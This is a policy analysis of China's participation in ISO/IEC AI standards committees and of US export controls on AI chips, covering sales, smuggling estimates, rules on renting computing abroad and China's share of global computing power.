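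A technical standard is a specification for building, testing or describing a product so that it performs adequately and works with other products. Containers from any factory stack on any container ship because their makers follow the same standard. Most AI standards so far are less concrete. They define terms, explain how to measure a model's accuracy or training data quality, or describe how a company should manage risk.

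Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, distinguishes de facto standards, which companies establish by dominating a market, from de jure standards, which recognized bodies adopt through a formal procedure. The two largest of these bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). As of 2010, they accounted for about 85 percent of international product standards, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024).

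ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but they can be valuable. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) explain that a company whose patented technology becomes a standard gets a head start and can collect royalties. Governments sometimes write standards into law. WTO rules also push members to use international rather than domestic standards when deciding which products may enter their markets.

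### From proposal to publication

Countries belong to ISO and IEC through national bodies. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization, represents the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government agency, represents China. Companies cannot be members, but their engineers attend as experts nominated by a national body. A multinational can therefore have employees in several delegations at once, which counts by country do not show.

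A full standard goes through four steps:

1. Proposal. A member or working group submits an outline and suggests a project editor. The national bodies then vote, over twelve weeks in the AI committee. Two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and several must promise experts.
2. Drafting. A working group of experts writes the text and works through comments from the members.
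3. National vote. The national bodies vote on a draft international standard. It passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. Publication. ISO and IEC publish the text, often three years or more after the proposal.

The committees also publish two lesser kinds of document, which need fewer votes than a full standard. A technical specification covers a subject that is not ready for a full standard, and a technical report contains information but no requirements.

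Each country has one vote, so China's counts the same as Luxembourg's. Influence comes mainly from work outside the votes. The country that holds a committee's secretariat administers the committee and helps set its agenda. A convenor runs a working group, and a project editor manages a draft and its wording. Submissions also matter, because people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard, as Sheehan and Feldgoise note.

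### SC 42 and its Chinese counterpart

In 2017, ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), set up a subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. ANSI, the American national body, holds the secretariat. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also from ANSI and will serve until the end of 2027, according to ISO. SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020, and an undated catalogue, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45. Indiplomacy (2026) reported that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States and China, were due at the subcommittee's plenary meeting in Singapore in April 2026.

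China follows this work through a national mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42. Like mirror committees in other countries, it reads international drafts, collects comments from domestic experts and decides the country's vote. It also writes China's own AI standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, runs the committee's secretariat.

The best recent account of China's mirror committee for SC 42 is the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a project through which the European Commission and European standards bodies keep a standards expert in China. According to the report, more than 100 Chinese experts were registered in SC 42 by December 2025, and the number of standards in China's domestic AI plan had grown from 280 to 344 in about six months.

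China's industry ministry set up a second AI standards committee, MIIT/TC01, around the end of 2024. Within a year it had more than 800 member organizations and eight working groups. SESEC expects it may compete with the older committee. MIIT/TC01 has already taken a method for testing robots and other "embodied" AI to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, while the older committee works mainly through SC 42. This possible rivalry makes it harder to see Chinese standards work as a single plan.

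### The growth in China's posts

China's participation in ISO and IEC has grown greatly since the late 1990s. The most recent ISO figures come from Clingendael, a Dutch research institute.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees and subcommittees joined | 465 in 2005 | 668 in 2021 | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| The same | 763 in 2024 | 778 in March 2025 | United States Studies Centre; Clingendael |
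| ISO secretariats | 69 in 2021 | 90 in March 2025 | Sheehan and Feldgoise; Clingendael |
| ISO secretariats and convenorships together | 21 in 1998 | 373 in 2023 | United States Studies Centre |
| IEC secretariats | 6 in 2012 | 15 in 2024 | United States Studies Centre |

By March 2025 China took part in far more ISO committees than the United States, which was in 562, but it was less prominent in running them. By Clingendael's figures, China held the third-largest number of secretariats, behind Germany with 134 and the United States with 92, although Clingendael calls its total the second largest. At the IEC, China ranked sixth with 15 secretariats, while Germany had 38.

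China holds far fewer leadership posts in ISO than the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, do together. The United States Studies Centre finds that OECD members held 84 percent of ISO secretariats and convenorships in 2023. Non-OECD countries other than China held 4.5 percent, which leaves China with about 11.5 percent. That is less than its shares of patents and scientific articles would suggest, although Chinese subsidies may inflate both.

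The number of committees joined is the weakest of these measures, because a country can join a committee and then send only one person, or no one with much to contribute. Iran joined 149 more ISO committees between 2017 and 2024, and the Centre could not explain why.

### What became of China's projects in SC 42

SC 42 has five numbered working groups. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists their convenors in November 2024 as coming from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. The Chinese convenor led Working Group 5, on computational approaches. SESEC reports that by December 2025 China also led Working Group 2, on data, which had an American convenor in the earlier list. Either the convenor changed in 2025 or one of the sources is wrong.

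Chinese experts had by then led six SC 42 documents to publication:

| Subject | Type | Committee agreed to start or ballot it | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of computational approaches | Technical report | Before October 2020 | 2021 |
| Measuring how well models classify things | Technical specification | October 2019 | 2022 |
| Process for managing data quality | Full standard | April 2020 | 2024 |
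| Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | Full standard | April 2020 | 2024 |
| Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification | April 2021 | 2024 |
| Overview of machine learning computing devices | Technical report | April 2022 | 2024 |

The six make up 10 to 13 percent of SC 42's output, depending on whether the total is the 45 standards in the catalogue or the 58 given on ISO's page. This is close to China's share of ISO leadership as a whole. Only two of the six are full standards. The six mostly cover measurement, description and process, so they probably offer fewer chances for patent royalties than the mobile phone standards that Chinese companies became known for.

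Chinese experts were leading another five projects at the end of 2025. Four cover a common way to describe machine learning models, the risks of generative AI, more efficient training, and adding knowledge to pretrained models. The fifth is a broader version of the 2022 document on measuring performance. The list comes from the Chinese mirror committee's presentation of its own record and leaves out any proposals that failed, so China's success rate is unknown.

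ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record six requests to put new projects to a ballot. Three of the suggested editors were Indian, one was Chinese, one Korean and one Japanese. The United States and Britain objected to the Chinese proposal on describing machine learning models, and seven other countries abstained. The proposal still went to a ballot and had become an approved project by the end of 2025.

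The United States and Britain each objected to four of the six proposals. An Indian proposal on the quality of generative AI's output had more opponents than the Chinese one. All six went to a ballot, which shows that the United States cannot use its secretariat to stop work it dislikes. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin report in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that Chinese proposals have met more skepticism in standards bodies as relations with the United States have worsened. The 2024 meeting does not show this, though six proposals are too few to rule it out.

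At the same meeting, SC 42 reappointed project editors for 27 posts. Germany, Britain and Japan each had four and China had two.

### The Chengdu plenary

JTC 1, the parent committee, met in Chengdu on November 10–14, 2025. China sent 29 of the more than 100 delegates, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*, which draws on a Chinese account. In that account, the Chinese delegation completed all its tasks. JTC 1 agreed to publish trend reports that Chinese experts had led on uncrewed systems and neuromorphic computing (computers designed to imitate networks of nerve cells). It reelected Chinese convenors for its groups on smart cities and uncrewed aircraft, and set up an ad hoc group on neuromorphic computing with Pan Gang of China as convenor.

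The new group's task was only to analyze the trend report and make recommendations by May 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025). That May, ISO/IEC JTC 1 reconstituted the group for further analysis and asked it to identify areas where standards might be useful. Six months after the Chengdu meeting, China had an early lead in a field that might one day need standards, but it had no project to write one.

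A Chinese expert, Yu Yuntao, chairs the JTC 1 subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces. Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of its work at a meeting in Chengdu, and JTC 1 asked for a progress report on clarifying it. The chair of JTC 1 itself will stay with an American nominee. ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026) records that the board appointed ANSI's candidate, Laura Lindsay, for 2027–2029.

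### Do the numbers mean capture?

Some observers think China's growing numbers reflect a state campaign to capture the standards system, and several facts support their view. SAC, a government agency, helps set China's strategy and represents the country at ISO and IEC. Clingendael reports that central and regional governments pay companies that lead standards work, and that China aims to lead more than 100 international projects by 2030. European and other practitioners say that Chinese delegates coordinate their votes, which the rules forbid. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal described two telecommunications meetings where Chinese participants had been instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal.

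China might also gain votes from other countries. It had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. Clingendael expects countries that use Chinese specifications to be more likely to support them in international bodies. This is plausible, but Chinese standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that many such memorandums have "no substance."

Sheehan and Feldgoise think the fear that China will capture standards bodies rests on a misunderstanding of how standards work. Anyone trying to force through a bad standard has to get it past experts and national bodies from many countries, then persuade companies to use it, and companies can ignore a standard that doesn't help them. Subsidies for each submission produce many weak Chinese proposals, which committees often dismiss quickly, so the number of submissions can rise without China gaining influence.

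Sheehan and Feldgoise's evidence includes comments that 15 American private-sector organizations, mostly industry associations, sent to the US government in 2021. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that some of the others may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. A later study for the US government, summarized by the United States Studies Centre, also found that American companies considered ISO and IEC robust and that participants with Chinese state backing had gained little effective influence.

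The argument that China is capturing standards bodies is stronger for the ITU, where governments are the members and procedures are weaker. Chinese companies' share of contributions to its telecommunications standards rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021. But many companies have stopped taking part in that work or following its standards, so China's share is highest in a body whose standards matter less. China could still disadvantage foreign companies by pushing a domestic standard through the ITU and then requiring it at home as an "international" one.

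For SC 42, the evidence favors Carnegie's reading. China has about a tenth of the output, one or two of the five main working groups and one vote, so it has not captured the committee. But the surveys of American companies date from 2021 and 2022, before four of the six Chinese-led documents came out. The argument that companies can ignore a bad standard is also weaker for AI than for many products, because governments are writing AI rules now and may refer to whatever standards exist. A consensus procedure can remove a bad clause, but it does less to stop one country from choosing many of the topics. ISO and IEC could help settle the question by publishing more data on votes and proposals.

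Zhu finds that companies and research institutes drafted all of China's national AI standards in force in 2024, while the state chose priorities, gave support and set limits. He calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led," so the term "state-directed" needs some care. The companies have their own reasons to take part. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that participants at a CESI symposium in April 2026 discussed how poor alignment with international standards was hampering Chinese AI companies abroad.

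China's investment in these committees is roughly what Kastner, Pearson and Rector's bargaining theory predicts. China had already learned the limits of setting standards alone. In 2003 it tried to require its own wireless security standard, WAPI, in all wireless devices sold in China. Zhu and colleagues recount that the United States and others objected, the dispute nearly went to the WTO, and China backed down. Wi-Fi became the normal standard in China too, though government departments and other sensitive institutions still have to use WAPI.

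### How Huawei stayed in the room

Huawei has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since May 16, 2019, so anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a license. Its engineers can still sit as experts for China in ISO and IEC. In standards work, the listing mainly created a problem for American engineers, who might break the law by explaining unpublished technology at a meeting that Huawei also attended.

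The US Commerce Department has rewritten its answer several times, as its notice in the Federal Register (2024) recounts:

- In May 2019, six days after the listing, it issued a temporary license that allowed American companies to keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei.
- In June 2020, shortly before that license ran out, it allowed releases of low-level technology to Huawei for standards work in general. The rule covered the company and 114 affiliates but, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted, not disclosures for commercial purposes.
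- In September 2022 it extended the permission to most other companies on the list and added some software. But it had by then listed hundreds of companies under other provisions, which the permission did not cover.
- In July 2024 it took qualifying releases out of the export rules altogether. The change applies to every party on the Entity List, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024).

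The 2024 exception covers only low-level technology and software, along with some encryption, and only for work on a standard that is public or that the participants intend to publish. It does not allow the sale of advanced chips to Huawei. According to CustomsMobile's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the provision was still in the regulations in January 2026.

The department kept widening the exception because the restrictions were hurting American companies. Some stopped sharing information in standards bodies because they could not be sure who else was taking part. Organizers began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The department concluded that losing American leadership in standards would threaten national security far more than releasing low-level technology would.

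Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence helps explain this. The United States holds a central position in SC 42 but cannot exclude a Chinese company from it. It can only order its own companies to keep quiet, which lets others write more of the standards. China's dependence on this network therefore gives Washington much less leverage than its dependence on foreign chips does.

### International standards inside China, and Europe's contacts

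The international committees also influence China's domestic standards. Some Chinese standards are identical to ISO ones, such as the general guidelines on risk management that China adopted in 2022. In 2021 the Chinese government set a goal of 85 percent alignment between its domestic standards and international ones. The United States Studies Centre notes that the goal is ambiguous, since China could reach it by adopting foreign standards or by exporting its own. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider the goal unrealistic for the foreseeable future.

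China often bases its AI standards on international frameworks but changes the contents. Its October 2025 standard for assessing how well organizations manage AI risk takes its description of the risk management process from an SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 23894, and adds a new scoring system. SESEC says the Chinese standard is neither an adoption nor a modified version of the international text. The standard is voluntary, but CESI plans trials in the software, internet, finance and defense industries, and SESEC warns that compliance may become a practical condition for doing business.

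The same pattern appears even where China leads the international work. Experts from Alibaba Cloud are contributing to SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI and are also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on those risks. They have used the international framework for the Chinese draft, but they said at a December 2025 meeting that its technical specifications would probably not suit China and would need substantial changes. Many Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the domestic standard first. If they do, Chinese companies may have to follow different standards at home and abroad.

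China relies more on purely domestic standards work for AI chips, where it is trying to make processors from different Chinese companies work together. In April 2026, two working groups reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing. One draft, for a common programming model for different kinds of chip, had state support, but SESEC reports that the response was overwhelmingly negative because many major chip producers could not meet its requirements.

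European standards bodies have stayed in contact with their Chinese counterparts. Europe adopted ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024, so companies there can reuse some of their risk management work in China. In July 2026 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The visit also included discussions with CESI and China's SC 42 mirror committee about possible cooperation on governance and testing (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The talks were exploratory, and the European side did not announce a joint standard.

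## American AI chips in China: sales, controls and indirect access

The United States can stop a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip, even one made in Taiwan, though it could not keep Huawei's engineers out of a standards meeting. China's AI companies once relied almost entirely on American chips. Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Washington restricted sales in stages from 2022 and later allowed some to resume. By then Chinese companies had found other ways to get American computing power, and Beijing was discouraging them from buying the chips that Washington had allowed again.

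### Four chokepoints

Making a leading AI chip takes companies in several countries, and at some stages very few can do the work:

- Design: Nvidia designs the most powerful AI chips. AMD, its main rival, is also American.
- Fabrication: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes a large share of Nvidia's best chips.
- Lithography: TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and they contain American components.
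- Memory: Leading AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it.

Manufacturing capacity is also short. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes growing strain on the supply chain, including advanced processors, memory and packaging. A supplier with more orders than it can fill can sell to other customers instead of Chinese ones, so shortages reduce the revenue suppliers lose to the controls.

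Most of these companies are not American, so the United States needs either their governments' help or legal authority over their products, and it uses both. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and has not let it ship EUV machines to China. For chips, Washington relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule.

American export law ordinarily covers goods that leave American territory, or foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule can also cover a foreign-made product that contains no American parts, if the factory used specified American technology, software or equipment to make it.

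If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI processor and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a license from the US Commerce Department to deliver the chip, because its plant runs partly on American equipment. This is true even if the order never passes through the United States. If TSMC delivered the chip without a license, the department could fine it or restrict its access to that equipment, which would cost TSMC far more than losing one customer.

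The tools inside the factory thus give the United States the jurisdiction that weaponized interdependence requires, wherever the factory is.

### The thresholds and the chips built to fit them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They required a license to export AI chips above a certain performance level, or equipment for making advanced chips, to China. BIS has since expanded the controls "in fits and starts" to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

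BIS now rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The figures below are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | US treatment of sales to China |
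|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Restricted from April 2025, some licenses from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Restricted since its launch |

The 2022 rule's criteria also included how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that exchange and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, which had the full processing power of the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped this criterion, which brought the H800 under the controls.

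Nvidia then produced the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but faster memory. Memory speed often matters more than processing power when a trained model is answering users, so TPP understates how useful the H20 was for that work.

In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies need for their own AI chips. The same package included *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which brought more foreign-made goods under American law. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Industry and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

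In April 2025 the US government tightened its controls on China by requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders that it could no longer use. The government started issuing licenses in July. But on July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and China later restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes.

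President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial, under which BIS normally refuses a license, to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter also has to certify several things:

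- The sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory will check the chips in the United States before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries. A Chinese company might therefore get a license to install H200s in Shanghai but would probably be refused one for its own data center in Malaysia.

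### What Nvidia sold

Permission to sell has led to few sales. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction. It puts their combined processing power at about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to roughly 1.5 million H20s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit operations by the H100's. Sales since the restriction have been tiny by comparison.

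| Period | Chip | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | Almost $18 billion |
| Quarter to July 2025 | H20 | None |
| Quarter to October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million |
| Quarter to July 2026 | H200 | Less than $0.9 billion |

The zero comes from Fortune (2025), which reported that a few Chinese customers had licenses by then. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, gave analysts the $50 million figure. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025). The last row is an upper limit because The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that the first licensed H200s brought in less than 1 percent of $89 billion in quarterly data center revenue.

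Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data center computing in China, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports the same assumption in Nvidia's November forecast. Nvidia was therefore not counting on Chinese orders, though it could still receive some.

Both governments held sales down, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The Associated Press says that American controls at first stalled the H200, and that Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to allow H200 sales. Beijing's reluctance is weak evidence that China was choosing to leave a US-led network, because a buyer with no political motive might also have hesitated to rely on what Washington offered. The offer was for a capped quantity of an older chip, under a license that Washington could refuse, and it came nine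 months after Washington had abruptly restricted the H20.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies kept using restricted chips after Nvidia stopped selling them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all AI computing power in China at the median estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

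Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them by simulation, repeatedly drawing random values for each uncertain quantity and recording the spread of results.

Epoch AI based its first estimate on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing from legitimate supply chains. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected, and reached a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

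The other estimate is based on vendors inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use brokers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, although the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and the missing Megaspeed chips may not be in China.

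The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI based its figure of 25 percent partly on research on tax evasion, and it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The combined range is narrower than that of either estimate because averaging two sets of random draws reduces the spread. But both estimates rely on some of the same reporting, so they are not independent, and the narrower range is not a reason for more confidence.

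Other researchers have reached similar estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 159,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, put the total through 2025 at 452,000. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took the vendor half of its model from CNAS.

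Customs records are a better check because they do not depend on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy very roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median estimate.

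Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, an importing country usually records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it believes they are going, so a Malaysian server that travels through Singapore can appear in one country's record of their trade but not in the other's. The gap also overlaps with the cases above, so adding them together would double-count.

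### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips in another country over the internet. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this remote use.

In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed a license to buy American AI chips. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had been buying Nvidia's newest chips without one. The gap in the rules seems to have opened a year earlier, when the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, though BIS maintained that the license requirement had been in place since 2023. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips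 they already had but did not define the term.

The remote-access rule of November 19, 2026 closed off much of the rental route. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

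The rule requires a license to sell chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. That is well below the 2,048 H800s on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024.

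Morrison Foerster explains several provisions that make the limit hard to avoid. Linked data centers count as one. The rule also applies to operators that start serving Chinese customers after installing the chips, and to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the value. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or risk losing future supplies. BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American companies there.

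Chinese developers expect the rule to delay their new models. Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major models and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the release may now slip into 2027. One source blamed part of that delay on American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers.

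Among larger companies, Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The rule was only days old, so it cannot explain all of these problems. Moonshot's figure is also a forecast for a complete loss of access, which licenses might prevent.

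The rental market shows early signs of adjusting. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in the following weeks.

### Five percent or ten percent of the world's computing power

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its later work on trade finds that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China.

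| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5 percent | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought, as of the end of 2025 | Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad |
| About 3 percent | The median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Legal purchases and computing rented abroad |
| About 10 percent | Chips that customs and production data place in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | Computing rented abroad |

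Smuggling probably explains much of the difference. The world total already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them, but it lists them under other owners. Counting them as China's raises its share from just over 5 percent to about 8 percent. China's customs data can also include chips that left another country illegally, as the Malaysian figures suggest. The rest of the gap may come from the later date of the trade figures or from error, since both totals are estimates.

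The 5 percent figure is the better measure of the share of computing that China controls, and 10 percent is better for the share physically in China. The 5 percent share had been falling, and Google alone owned about 25 percent. Chinese developers can use more computing than either figure suggests because both omit rented computing, though the November rule is aimed at those rentals. H100-equivalents measure rated speed, and chips differ in how much of that speed they deliver in practice.

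### Half a million newspaper articles

The controls cause an immediate shortage of chips, and they may also have changed what the Chinese government wants. In *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in China's official newspapers, which are useful for this because the state controls them and many are written for officials, not the public.

The team collected 482,220 articles published between 2005 and 2021 from a database of more than 650 newspapers. It chose articles with "innovation," "technology" or "science and technology" in the title and removed any that mentioned the coronavirus or vaccines. It then tracked two groups of terms month by month, one about technology security (such as "network security" and "data sovereignty") and one about decoupling (such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance").

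The study tests whether two American shocks changed the language. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how American technology companies helped the government spy abroad. Security terms became much more common after that and stayed common. In April 2018 the US government cut ZTE off from American chips, and the use of decoupling terms then rose sharply.

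Tan and colleagues explain this through disagreement inside the Chinese state. The military and the main planning agency had long worried about foreign technology, while the commerce and foreign ministries saw more to gain from it. A sudden, public demonstration of China's vulnerability gave leaders something to align these agencies around. In April 2014 the newspaper of the Communist Party's training school wrote that "we cannot always be tenants in cyberspace." Policy documents also show that control over science and technology became more centralized. In 2020 and 2021, China passed a new export control law and several measures against foreign sanctions.

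The timing is the study's best evidence. The balance of power between the two countries shifts slowly, so it cannot easily explain a jump within months. Tan and colleagues also tracked terms related to Xi Jinping, who took power in late 2012, and argue that his rise does not explain the pattern.

Still, newspaper language shows what the state wanted officials to hear, and it may follow a decision rather than cause one. Chinese worries about foreign technology also predate both shocks. The data end in 2021, before the AI chip controls, so the study can show only that an earlier cut-off pushed China toward self-reliance. Two of the study's four authors, Farrell and Newman, proposed the idea of weaponized interdependence, so they are testing a prediction close to their own.

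Under the theory, good news about interdependence could also help the ministries that want it. Beijing's response suggests that permission to buy the H200 was not such news, perhaps because permission that Washington can withdraw is little evidence that dependence is safe.

### Arguments over the controls

Supporters of the controls can point to China's shortage of AI chips. Demand there exceeds supply, China's share of computing power is small, and analysts told the Associated Press that advanced training in China still relies on Nvidia. Epoch AI also doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the largest American companies. If Moonshot is right about its release schedule, the controls can slow a leading Chinese developer considerably.

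Export controls and the resulting scarcity of chips have made it harder for Chinese companies to keep up, but so far not impossible. The Business Times notes that these companies have challenged their American rivals despite years of controls, partly by developing models at much lower cost.

Another objection to the controls is that chips are smuggled into China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. CNAS presents this as a reason for better enforcement, so the evidence can support stricter controls as well as their repeal. Smuggling may have added more than 50 percent to the chips China obtained legally or made itself, which is a serious weakness in the policy, but smuggled chips are still only about 3 percent of the world total.

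Huang argues for selling on commercial grounds. He says the United States should protect national security but also compete and maximize its exports, and that Nvidia's Chinese competitors are now "giants". Huawei's growth, covered in the next section, partly supports his argument, though Nvidia would profit directly from the policy he recommends. The harm to Nvidia is also hard to see in its accounts. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, and almost none of it came from China.

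The claim that sales would keep China dependent is harder to judge. The model of hub attachment supports it, because Chinese purchases would strengthen Nvidia's position. But China's turn toward self-reliance dates to 2013 and 2018 in the newspaper study, before the AI chip controls, and the Chinese government discouraged purchases even after the US allowed them. Lifting the controls now would probably give Chinese developers more computing power, but their government would probably keep building a domestic supply.

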